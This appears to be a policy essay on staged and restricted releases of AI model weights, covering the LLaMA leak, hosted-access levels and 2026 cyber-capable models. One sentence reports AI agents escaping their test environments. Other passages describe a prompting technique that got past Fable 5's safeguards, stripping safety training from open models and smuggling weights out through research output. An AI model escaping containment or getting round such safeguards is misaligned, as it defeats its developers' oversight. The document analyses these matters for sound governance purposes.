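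This answer works for a social media platform that checks its own posts, but less well for phishing emails and private messages, which outsiders rarely see in bulk. Detecting machine-written text also does not identify the model that wrote it, so even a careful platform could not easily have told LLaMA's output from ChatGPT's. OpenAI found hundreds of people misusing GPT-3 because their requests went through its computers, but nobody had a similar record of requests to LLaMA. The documented cases mostly involve people who had to attract attention, such as chatbot makers, sellers of criminal services and a propaganda network, whereas a fraudster working alone has every reason to avoid it.

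If ten fraud operations had used LLaMA and each had a 5% chance of being publicly traced to it, there would be a 60% chance that no report appeared. Someone who initially thought ten operations and none were equally likely should still put the chance of ten at about 37% after seeing no reports. The numbers are made up, but they show why a few months without reports should change someone's view only slightly.

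Narayanan and Kapoor wanted companies that host models to publish audits of misuse, and social media platforms to measure how much machine-written misinformation they carry. The platform studies would have helped with LLaMA, but the audits would not have, because no company hosted it.

### What Meta lost

After the leak, Meta could no longer use researchers' findings to decide who should have LLaMA's weights. While access was restricted, Meta could still have stopped new approvals or opened the model to everyone, but after a week that choice no longer mattered much. When the Stanford team asked for guidance on releasing a modified LLaMA, the original was already on BitTorrent.

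It also lost contact with most of the people using the model, since it had no way to reach someone who used the torrent.

The leak also left no time to prepare the public and gave defenders no head start with the model. Stability AI at least added a safety classifier when it published Stable Diffusion, while the leaked LLaMA was a raw model with no training to refuse requests and no guide for people building on it.

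The leak also changed who benefited from early access. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, told CyberScoop that LLaMA was "in the worst place of all" because it was still fairly closed to the general public, yet any malicious person who looked for it could get it. Many people who respected the licence stayed away. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in an interview before Llama 2's release that reputable companies had not tried to put LLaMA into their products.

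The leak was a poor substitute for a planned public stage. The people who used the leaked weights were disproportionately hobbyists and people willing to ignore the licence, so the leak showed less of the benefit that an open release would have had. For the same reason, it should have been a fairly severe test of misuse, but nobody could record the results.

Stella Biderman, who directs the AI research organisation EleutherAI, told The Verge that ignoring a company's good-faith conditions would make it harder for people to release things in future.

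### Meta's response

Meta told Vice in a statement that it shared models so researchers could help evaluate and improve them, and that its strategy balanced "responsibility and openness". Guzman (2023) reported in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate* that the company would not give up its open research practices.

Meta tried to remove copies of LLaMA. Its notice to GitHub (Meta, 2023) named a single page, Presser's download script, and stated that most or all of the copies other users had made of that page infringed in the same way. GitHub applied the notice to the network of 403 pages, but this did not affect the torrent. Vaughan-Nichols (2023) wrote in *Meta releases big new open source AI large language model* that Meta eventually gave up on removing the copies. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs at the time, later said the attempt to keep LLaMA restricted was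 like Swiss cheese.

On 6 June 2023, US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to Zuckerberg. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023) includes the full letter. They argued that Meta should have expected the model to spread and appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of that risk. In their example, ChatGPT refused to write a message in which a scammer pretends to be someone's son and asks for money, while LLaMA wrote it. They also reported that people had used LLaMA to generate profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder.

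The senators accepted that open models can help researchers find and fix weaknesses, and that closed ones can concentrate power in a few companies. Their complaint was mostly about the process. They asked nine questions, with a deadline of 15 June, including:

- how many researchers Meta had approved, and by what criteria;
- what it had done to prevent the weights from spreading, and to track misuse afterwards;
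- whether it had considered giving researchers hosted access instead;
- whether it had a rule for when a model is too capable to publish.

These were the right questions for judging a restricted stage. Meta answered none of the four when it announced Llama 2 six weeks later, and it did not mention the leak in the announcement.

### The decision to publish Llama 2

Meta offered Llama 2 free for research and commercial use, though companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission. Meta argued mainly that open models would let businesses and researchers build with technology they could not afford to develop themselves. It also argued that open models would be safer, because many people could test them and find problems quickly. The safety argument is sound for finding faults but weaker for fixing them, since old copies keep working. Meta also cited the "huge demand"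 for LLaMA, referring to the 100,000 requests for access.

Goldman (2024), in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*, interviewed several of Meta's leaders, whose accounts suggest that demand mattered a great deal. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said they were surprised by how many researchers and developers wanted the leaked model. People wrote directly to LeCun, Zuckerberg and the chief technology officer urging Meta to open it, and the leaders held weekly calls to debate whether to do so. Opponents asked how Meta would make money from a free product, and what would happen legally if somebody used it for hacking. Zuckerberg made the final decision.

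The preference for openness was older than the leak, however. The New York Times reported that LeCun's researchers had wanted to release LLaMA itself openly, but that the legal and policy teams had resisted. Meta had also been criticised in November 2022 for Galactica, a science chatbot that invented research papers, and had withdrawn it after three days. LeCun publicly said that reaction was why Meta restricted LLaMA. The restricted stage therefore looks more like an attempt to avoid another scandal than to gather evidence about a wider release.

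Research on LLaMA did influence its successor. Zuckerberg said in the same interview that much of the feedback concerned how to fine-tune models to make them safer, and that Meta was learning from projects outside the company. But he was describing the whole community around LLaMA, including people who may never have applied for it. None of these accounts mentions a finding about misuse by approved researchers that affected the decision.

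Meta got its safety evidence mainly from employees and outside testers who attacked Llama 2 before its release. It also adopted a policy against using the model to harass, mislead or defraud people, according to Axios' *Meta releases latest AI model for commercial use* (2023). Developers soon made uncensored versions by removing the model's safety training. According to Meta's *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2* (2023), the company received more than 150,000 download requests in the first week, more than it had reported for LLaMA in almost five months.

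## Widening access while the developer keeps the weights

Hosted access lets a developer admit more people over time and allow them to do more with the model without giving anyone the weights. The two senators raised this alternative with Meta.

### Four levels of access

As a developer lets people do more with a model, the developer has more activity to log. Once it publishes the weights, it can see almost none of what people do with the model.

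| Level | What the developer can log | What it can revoke | What it cannot observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored queries | Requests, answers and the account behind them | An account, a type of answer or the whole model | Who is really using the account, and what they do with the answers |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Also the training data and every use of the modified model | Also the modified model | Why the user chose that data, and whether it hides something harmful |
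| Remote white-box access | Also which internals a researcher reads or changes, and how much data leaves | Also the researcher's workspace | What the researcher does elsewhere with the results |
| Public weights | Downloads from its own page | Further downloads from that page | Nearly all use and modification |

What a developer can log depends on what it has promised its customers. Some businesses use hosted models under zero data retention, which means the host does not store their requests. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warns that these customers may face limits on its most permissive models, and that OpenAI may see less when people reach a model through another company's platform. In June 2026 Anthropic instead began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic through other platforms, partly to catch attacks spread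 over many requests. It deletes the data afterwards in almost all cases, so its logs would usually hold only part of a misuse project that lasts several months.

Keeping the weights does not stop people from copying a model's abilities. A rival can train its own model on large numbers of the original model's answers, a method called distillation, and then publish the new model's weights. Anthropic's June release included software that looks for signs of distillation and sends suspicious requests to a weaker model.

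With hosted fine-tuning, users train a modified version of a model that stays on the host's computers. Thinking Machines offers this through Tinker, where users supply their own data and choose how the training works, and the company acknowledges that this allows worse misuse than queries alone. Hosts also have to look for harmful training data that users have disguised as harmless. Casper and colleagues argue that this problem mostly disappears when hosted fine-tuning is a step towards open weights. The developer wants to see realistic misuse, so it will typically not restrict the data, and users have little reason to disguise it. This seems optimistic, because a fraudster would still want to hide from a company that keeps records and knows who holds the account.

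With remote white-box access, a researcher's code runs on the developer's machines, where it can read the model's internal activity or alter its weights. Legitimate research can produce a lot of data, so someone could smuggle out the weights among the results. Limiting outgoing data slows this down. The imaginary 40-billion-parameter model takes up 40 gigabytes if each weight is stored in 8 bits. One researcher would need 400 days to copy it at a limit of 100 megabytes a day, but only four days at 10 gigabytes a day. Several researchers could copy it faster by pooling their allowances.

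This level of access can supply most of the evidence about worst-case misuse that a developer would otherwise get by handing out copies of the weights. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* ranks audits with full access and careful selection of training data as the two most important techniques for managing open-weight risk. The institute notes that once the weights are public, a developer can still try to make the model obsolete by releasing a safer one.

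Monitored public use also gives the developer information that neither of the two designs compared earlier provides. In the phishing example, the developer could not know how often the public would succeed with the full model until everyone could download it. If the public can first query the full model on the developer's computers, the developer can estimate that success rate before releasing the weights. The weights and the audience then stay the same at the final release, but the developer loses its logs and its control over the model.

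### Thinking Machines' proposal

After releasing Inkling in July 2026, Thinking Machines proposed a sequence that uses all of these levels before any open release:

1. Defenders get early access to query the model, so that they can find weaknesses and repair their systems.
2. Vetted defenders fine-tune it to build tools that detect and block attacks.
3. Vetted safety researchers get white-box access to study how the model fails.
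4. The public uses it under monitoring, so that the company can see patterns of misuse that may appear once the controls come off.

The company would widen access only when the evidence supported it, and might later publish a model it had held back if defences improved.

The second step has the weakest evidence. Thinking Machines gives two examples of defenders who benefited from fine-tuning. The team that won a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss into classifiers that judge content against a written policy. But OpenAI already held those weights, so its example is little evidence of what outsiders could build through a hosted service.

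Thinking Machines does not say what evidence should justify moving from one step to the next, which is the hardest question. It also does not say how uncertainty should affect the decision, which changes in a model should halt the staged release, or how to measure whether defenders are ready. It has promised a fuller framework with conditions for stopping. Until then, a company that wants to release its weights could treat any stage without reported problems as good enough. Applying Kaur's rule, by contrast, would require the company to state how much worse it considers a dangerous release than a needless delay, and to estimate how often each stage would miss a dangerous model.

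The company's wish for quick stages makes this harder, because white-box research and the study of public misuse both take time.

### Sharing part of a model

Casper and colleagues describe three techniques that fall between hosting a model and publishing it. In each, users run at least some of the computation on their own hardware but cannot run the full model independently.

**Split inference** divides the model between the user's device and the developer's server. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each passing numbers to the next. The user might hold the first and last layers while the server holds the middle ones. The user can then inspect and change part of the model, and the developer can count how often each account uses the rest and revoke that account's access.

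The method runs on ordinary hardware, which makes it the most practical of the three for large models, but it is slow. The two machines have to exchange data for every token, so if an exchange takes 50 milliseconds, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 50 seconds longer. Users can also record what goes into and comes out of the hidden layers and train a replacement for them. Attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden portion, and researchers do not yet understand how the difficulty grows with the size of the model or the share that is hidden. Hiding more layers is probably safer, but a model with nearly all its layers hidden is not very different from a hosted one. Some research on split inference also aims to conceal users' inputs from the server, but a developer looking for misuse needs to see them.

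**Hardware locking** makes a model run only on secure machines certified for it, which would stop an approved researcher from posting a working copy online. But users need specialised hardware, and someone has to build the certification system and maintain it as models and machines change, which smaller developers may not be able to afford. With locking alone, the developer also can't see what an approved machine is doing. Casper and colleagues think hardware locking could be useful only in niche applications.

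**Homomorphic encryption** allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The developer would publish an encrypted model, and only the developer could encrypt inputs for it. Users would run the model themselves but would have to send each input to the developer first, so the developer could log or refuse the request. This is close to ideal in principle, but existing systems can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, and even the smallest GPT-2 has 124 million.

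### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Two companies restricted access to hosted models in 2026 because the models were good at hacking. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave access to large technology firms such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). It did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, but wanted to release equally capable models once it had adequate safeguards.

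Six weeks later, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous model. The main constraint was now reporting and fixing flaws rather than finding them. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had fixed only 75. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws, and some maintainers asked it to slow down. The count of fixes was early, since maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and it missed some unannounced fixes.

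Thinking Machines' proposal lacks a measure such as the share of flaws found by a model that maintainers have fixed. A developer could, for instance, keep the model restricted until that share reaches a set level. The rule would have to account for large differences among defenders. Businesses using a public Anthropic model to repair their own code fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, while open-source projects often depend on volunteers.

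The results changed how Anthropic ran the restricted programme. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic announced that about 150 more organisations would join, including some in power, water and healthcare, and that it would shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them.

It is much less clear that the results changed the public release. On 2 June, Anthropic also wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built the safeguards needed for a general release. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards it described as robust enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the public version came less than three months after Anthropic considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

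Fable 5 used classifiers, separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic's evidence that they worked came from attacks by its own staff and outside testers, including more than 1,000 hours of testing in a public bounty programme that found no universal way around them. The company did not say that partners' use of Mythos Preview had shaped the classifiers. This is unsurprising, because approved defenders rarely behave like criminals, and their requests would be more useful for measuring how often a classifier blocks legitimate work.

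Anthropic also gave its partners Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with the hacking safeguards lifted, so the restricted group kept its advantage after the public release. A staged release of weights cannot do this, because everyone has the same files once the developer publishes them. In October, Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into a broader programme with three levels of access, for which security professionals can apply.

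### How long defenders have

Fable 5 came 63 days after the first Glasswing announcement. On Commey's baseline, a stage that long would give defenders about a 46% chance of being ready in time. This understates their head start, because the public version blocked most requests related to hacking. The more important deadline was when another developer would offer similar abilities without safeguards. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Tech Brew's *Calculated risks* notes that open-weight models tend to catch up with closed ones within months.

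A head start also has to reach enough people. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools, but Glasswing had about 200 members after its expansion. Its members maintain software that many others use, so one repair can protect millions of people. Those people are protected only after they install it.

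### The outsiders who reached Mythos Preview

The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview began on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, a small group in a private Discord channel guessed the model's web address and got in through an outside contractor's systems. Fortune reported that one member worked for a contractor and that the group used information about Anthropic's practices that other hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training company. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that the access had affected its core systems.

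The group had reportedly used the model continuously for about two weeks and still had access when the story broke. Anthropic could log that use and end it at any point, so it had either not noticed or not acted. Logs help only if someone recognises misuse in them, and a stranger using a contractor's access can look very much like the contractor. In June, Anthropic announced that new partners had to meet its security requirements before getting access, but did not mention the intrusion.

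### GPT-5.4-Cyber and Trusted Access

On 14 April 2026, OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber only to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers in the highest tiers of its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. The model is a version of the public GPT-5.4, fine-tuned to refuse fewer security requests and to analyse compiled software without the source code. OpenAI said it was expanding the whole programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It could admit so many because it automated part of the vetting. Individuals submit a photo of a government identity document, which a company called Persona processes (Willison, 2026). This handles large numbers far better than Meta's manual checks did, but both methods mostly establish who somebody is.

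OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows what the levels meant in practice three weeks later. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an attack for a publicly known flaw. With trusted access, the same model wrote the attack and a vulnerable server to test it on, but refused to aim it at a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber built the tool for attacking a live target and demonstrated it on a test service. OpenAI said that it meant GPT-5.5-Cyber to be more permissive than GPT-5.5, but not much more capable. Someone who got hold of an approved account would therefore mostly face fewer refusals rather than gain new abilities.

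OpenAI reported much less than Anthropic about what it learned. It said that testers had used GPT-5.5-Cyber to confirm serious flaws, and promised a technical account later. It expected to broaden access as its identity checks and misuse monitoring improved, but did not name a finding from approved users that had changed its plans. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, reported in November that OpenAI had trained the next model in the series to be more cautious about users' intentions. AI agents had escaped their test environments that summer, and those escapes may have influenced OpenAI more than anything the vetted defenders told it.

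There seem to be no public reports of outsiders using GPT-5.4-Cyber, but in a programme of this size somebody will probably share an account eventually. If 5,000 people each had a 1 in 100,000 chance per day of passing on access, as in the earlier model, there would be an even chance of at least one of them doing so within two weeks. OpenAI would then need to find and close that account.

### The suspension of Fable 5

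Anthropic had to shut off access to Fable 5 three days after releasing it. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, the US government ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it announced the same day that it would disable both models for all its customers (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

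According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government was alarmed because researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same flaws. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted more harmless programming work. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed (Fortune, 2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day.

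After one public release, somebody found a weakness, and the developer, which had kept the weights private, withdrew the model, repaired the safeguard and restored access within 19 days. Meta could do none of this once LLaMA's weights had leaked.

The episode also shows that users who depend on a host can lose access even when the host objects. Anthropic thought the order was a mistake but had to comply, and the order cut off defenders who had been using Mythos 5 to secure critical software. Some American organisations regained access after the government approved it on 26 June, while Anthropic was still negotiating for other partners. Defenders with their own copy of the weights could have kept working.

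### What the logs leave out

Hosting a model can help the developer assess several factors that a restricted release to researchers leaves unknown. The developer can count how many people want the model and see what they ask for, including misuse that nobody predicted, such as the medical spam that OpenAI found on GPT-3. But people behave differently when they know a company is recording them, and those with the most to hide may not use the hosted model at all. The Russian network CopyCop, for example, ran its own models, as do many people who make child abuse imagery.

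Suppose that 1,000 in every million people would misuse a model if nobody were watching, and that four in five of them avoid a service that keeps logs. The developer would find at most 200 of them. Its count is therefore a minimum, and it has no good way to learn how many more people would misuse the model unwatched. Comparing an earlier model's logs with its misuse after an open release would help only for misuse that leaves public traces, such as the deepfake versions on Civitai.

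The safeguards on a hosted model also distort the evidence. When a classifier blocks a request, the developer sees the attempt but not whether the answer would have helped the user. Removing the safeguards to find out may enable real harm. The developer could instead run a sample of the blocked requests on an unprotected internal copy and have experts judge the answers, but this would not capture what the user would have asked next. A blocked request is also not always a sign of misuse. Anthropic tuned Fable 5's safeguards to catch some harmless requests, so the share of sessions that triggered them, fewer than 5%, only roughly indicates how many people had bad intentions.

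The largest gap in what hosted access can show is offline modification. Hosted fine-tuning shows what individual users do with their own data, but open weights let thousands of people build on one another's modified copies, as happened with the celebrity deepfakes on Civitai. New tools can also appear after a release, as DreamBooth did once Stable Diffusion's weights were public. A host could offer such a technique and watch how people use it, but only if it knew the technique existed.

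## Arguments for and against restricting who goes first

Few developers that publish weights document a restricted stage beforehand, and few meet all of Paskov and colleagues' criteria for evaluating open-weight models. Casper and colleagues reviewed sixteen models, none with any mention of staging, but this is fairly weak evidence that nobody stages. If developers staged one release in six, a random sample of sixteen would include no staged releases about 5% of the time, and Casper and colleagues chose popular models rather than a random sample.

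Two releases from 2026, Z.AI's GLM-5.3 and Thinking Machines' Inkling, come close to giving researchers access first. But in both cases the outsiders were testing the model for the developer, whereas the researchers who received OPT-175B chose their own research questions.

Without a restricted stage, most open-weight models would probably be released with little testing of what people could do with modified weights. This makes the case for such a stage stronger than it would be if every developer tested its models as OpenAI tested gpt-oss.

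### The case for waiting

People who favour a restricted stage usually start by arguing that developers can't take weights back after releasing them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, that open weights come with "no undo button". They want developers to open a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be managed, and to withhold or restrict it when there is a credible threat of misuse. A researcher-only stage would fit between those two outcomes, but so would hosted access.

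Özcan and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning a model for an innocent purpose can weaken its safety training, and that standard evaluations often miss the change. This is an argument for open-ended research access, because researchers who fine-tune a model to classify clinical data could notice that it had stopped refusing dangerous requests, even if they had no plan to study misuse.

A common reply is that open-weight models have not yet caused a disaster. Özcan and colleagues accept this but are not reassured, because so few people test for dangerous abilities in advance that the world might learn of one only after somebody had used it. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter dated 24 July 2026, takes the other side. More than 200 companies and organisations signed it, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. They concede that weights are hard to control after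 release, but want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

The two sides disagree partly about what counts as demonstrating a harm. Waiting until people have been harmed would make every protection too late for a model that nobody can recall. If a successful test by researchers is enough, releasing the weights to researchers first could satisfy both sides for harms that a few skilled people can demonstrate. It would not satisfy them for harms such as deepfakes, which depend on how many people take part.

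Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, an article about a Chinese developer of open-weight models, argues that developers need to test models before publishing them so that they notice when one is capable enough to be dangerous. It concedes that DeepSeek's v3.2 probably was not, but cites Stable Diffusion 1.5 as a warning. People discovered only after that model's release that it could generate child sexual abuse material, and copies kept circulating after its removal. Releasing Stable Diffusion to researchers first would have helped only if somebody had looked for the problem, which is hard because making such images is a crime in many countries, even for researchers.

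There is less direct evidence that a short delay helps defenders. The best evidence comes from the first six weeks of Project Glasswing, when Anthropic and its partners found flaws much faster than maintainers could fix them. A few weeks' head start therefore seems long enough to find many flaws but too short to fix most of them.

The signatories of the July letter argue for open weights on the grounds that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. That reasoning supports giving defenders the weights early at least as well, because an immediate public release gives attackers and defenders the same model on the same day.

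### Who gets left out

Restricting first access also requires choosing who gets it, and criteria like Meta's for OPT-175B favour established researchers. An independent programmer may have neither publications nor an institutional email address, and a student may have the email address but no publications. Yet some of the most informative outside work on GPT-2 in 2019 came from an undergraduate in Munich and two master's students at Brown, who showed how hard or easy the model was to copy.

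Releasing weights to researchers first also leaves out many people, many of whom live far from the big laboratories. Özcan and colleagues cite a GitHub report that counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, about twice as many as the year before. The report also found a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America, which Özcan and colleagues attribute indirectly to open AI tools. A researcher in Lagos with no published papers would lose the most from a stage that favors applicants with publications, and she might be the only applicant planning to test the model in Yoruba.

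One reply is that the exclusion is temporary. This is convincing when the stage lasts six weeks, but much less so for LLaMA, whose licence for researchers had no end date. Even six weeks can matter to someone whose rivals can publish first.

Another reply is that developers could change the criteria. A developer mainly needs to know who the recipients are and what they plan to do. Publications are a poor proxy for this, and OpenAI now verifies thousands of people for its security models using identity documents. A developer could also accept a reference from someone it already trusts, or reserve some places for independent applicants chosen by lottery.

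Admitting more people raises the chance of a leak, but perhaps not by much. At the leak rate assumed earlier, 1 in 100,000 per holder per day, a two-month stage with 500 researchers has a 26% chance of leaking. Adding 100 independent researchers raises this to 30%. If the independent researchers were five times as likely to leak, perhaps because they have no employer, the chance would be 45%. Whether the added risk is justified depends on what they might find, and a developer that was unsure could offer them hosted access first.

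Publishing the weights to everyone does not make access equal either, because large models need expensive hardware. The signatories of the July letter ask policymakers to expand access to computing power for start-ups and researchers. For a university that cannot afford to run a 400-billion-parameter model, that access would probably help more than ending a restricted stage two months earlier.

### When people can already download something similar

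Developers probably find the objection about marginal risk most persuasive. If the public can already download an equally capable model, withholding a new one protects almost nobody. This is correct for most releases. Özcan and colleagues note that among the ten text-generation models downloaded most from Hugging Face, some were about 400 times larger than others. Size is an imperfect guide to danger, but vetting researchers for the smallest of these models would waste everyone's time.

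The argument is weaker when a developer only assumes that its model is comparable to existing ones. OpenAI had to fine-tune and test gpt-oss to find out how it compared with its rivals. Few model families meet Paskov and colleagues' criteria, so many claims of low marginal risk probably rest on general benchmarks. Vetted researchers could check these claims during a restricted stage.

It also matters how soon a comparable model will arrive if none exists yet. Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones vary:

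- Epoch AI, a research group, put the gap at 5 to 22 months in 2024, depending on the task, as Özcan and colleagues report.
- Casper and colleagues cite estimates of 6 to 12 months.
- The UK AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the gap in hacking abilities was four to seven months, according to Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*.

The three estimates measure different things, so they do not prove a steady narrowing, though many people believe in one.

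If the institute is right, a developer that publishes weights matching the best closed model at hacking gives attackers an unmonitored copy of that ability four to seven months earlier than they would otherwise get one. A two-month restricted stage removes between 29% and 50% of that extra time. As the gap narrows, there is less harm for a restricted stage to prevent, but a short stage can prevent a larger share of it.

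Commey's model of defenders and attackers gives similar results. The table uses the model's three-month average for defenders but shortens the attackers' wait to match the institute's estimate. It shows the chance that defenders are ready in time, ignoring leaks.

| Average time until attackers get a comparable model | Two-month stage | Six-month stage |
|---|---|---|
| A little over a year | 45% | 74% |
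| Seven months | 43% | 66% |
| Four months | 39% | 55% |

Faster rivals barely reduce the value of a two-month stage, because it ends before most of them arrive, but they can reduce the value of a six-month stage by up to a quarter. If the institute's estimate holds for other abilities too, it is a reason to keep stages short and prepare defenders beforehand, but only a weak reason to abandon staging.

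The calculation assumes that no one controls when a rival model arrives, which is not quite true. Hedlin names four capable Chinese open-weight models: GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. If four developers had comparable models and all waited two months, the public would get access two months later. But if one published immediately, the other three would gain almost no protection by waiting, and each could truthfully say so to defend publishing too.

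Small increases in capability also add up, as Wallace and colleagues warned. After fifteen releases, each 5% more capable than the best model before it, the last model is about twice as capable as the starting model. Özcan and colleagues make the related complaint that, without common standards, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to open.

### DeepSeek's three levels

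On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a release policy that includes a comparison with existing models. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi, describes a 12-page document covering hacking, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. DeepSeek restates its commitment to open weights and assigns each new model one of three levels in each area of risk.

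| Level | How the model compares | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual evaluation |
| L2 | Level with that model or better, but below the leading models | An analysis of how close the model comes to set red lines, strict safeguards (preferably ones that still work after release), consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
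| L3 | Level with the leading models or better | The same analysis, which must show a documented safety margin, and the committee's approval |

DeepSeek assesses open weights and its hosted service separately because the service's filters are not included with the weights. Any model it intends to open must be tested without those filters, according to 刘 (2026) in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, an article for the business news outlet Yicai.

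The policy therefore barely provides for limited release. At L2, DeepSeek must consider staging but can decide against it. At L3, it must either publish with a safety margin or not publish. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), if the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability. These accounts leave open who would go first in a staged release, how long the stage would last, and whether the first group would get the weights or only the hosted model.

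Mentioning staging only at L2 is a little odd. Outside evidence would be most valuable at L3, where a mistake about the safety margin would give everyone a model as capable as the best in the world. A leak would also be most harmful at L3, which may explain the omission. Giving vetted testers hosted access would avoid that risk, and DeepSeek already has a hosted service.

Levels defined by comparison also change with time. A model that is L2 in January may be L1 by June because another developer has published something stronger. Waiting can thus move a model into an easier category even if nobody learns anything new about it. Comparison makes sense as a measure of marginal risk, but it means that the least careful developer helps set the threshold for everyone who uses such a rule. DeepSeek seems to have anticipated part of this problem, since 程 reports that the company's risk estimates must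 record a model's cumulative contribution to danger as well as its marginal one.

Outsiders would have trouble checking how DeepSeek applies the rules. The ethics committee has at least seven members from the company's own management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and invites outside experts when it sees a need. DeepSeek records the safety margin internally, but promises to publish a summary of its test results and its reasons for release with every model. It has also used an outside evaluator, the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, which published an assessment of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 on 25 November.

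The document was no longer on DeepSeek's website by 4 December, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网). It is unclear whether DeepSeek withdrew the policy, is revising it, or published it too early.

### A restriction that a leak could end

Meta's experience with LLaMA suggests that releasing weights only to researchers may not keep others from getting them. A developer that has publicly said the model is under control may also be slower to warn defenders.

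Even if the weights leak, staging protects them until that day. At the assumed leak rate, a two-month stage with 668 holders keeps the weights from the public for an average of 49 days out of 60. With 100 holders, the average is 58 days. If holders leak ten times as often, which is plausible given Stable Diffusion's record, the averages fall to 15 and 45 days. Restricting the first release to a small group is therefore worthwhile even under pessimistic assumptions, while a stage with several hundred holders may delay public access by only a couple of weeks.

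Those days are more useful if the developer has planned for a leak. It could prepare its detector, its guide for people building on the model and its warning to defenders before any researcher downloads the files, then publish all three as soon as a copy appears online.

### Rivals who do not wait

Delay has a commercial cost, which people in 2026 usually describe in terms of competition between the United States and China. Hedlin argues that if the United States gave up on open weights, Chinese models would spread everywhere, and some might be more dangerous. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief, write that wide adoption of Chinese open-weight models may change whose technology the world relies on. American developers can't count on Beijing to slow its companies down. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that observers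 have predicted a more closed Chinese system since January 2025, but the open releases have continued.

Most of this argument is against banning open weights or leaving them to China. A restricted stage has much smaller drawbacks than a ban. If a new model would be the best one available to download for five months, a two-month restricted stage takes up 40% of that lead. The developer can sell hosted access during that stage, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3, but this does not help customers who chose open weights to keep their data on their own machines.

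Timing may also matter less than price. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, an October 2026 brief from the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, attributes the success of Chinese models largely to their low cost. Any company with servers can host the same public weights, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. A two-month stage delays that competition but doesn't change its effect on price.

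The brief also blames unpredictability. American developers release open models voluntarily and one at a time, so people who build on them cannot plan for the next one. Leading AI companies have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law, which would protect them from liability when they cooperate against threats such as the theft of their models. The Manhattan Institute proposes that companies using the safe harbour be required to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model passes an independent risk evaluation.

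A company cannot guarantee a release date and also let evaluators stop the release. It could get most of the benefits of both by fixing the date of the decision instead and publishing in advance which findings would postpone the release. Giving vetted researchers the weights before that date would work well with this approach. The evaluators would also be independent, unlike the partners OpenAI chose for GPT-2.

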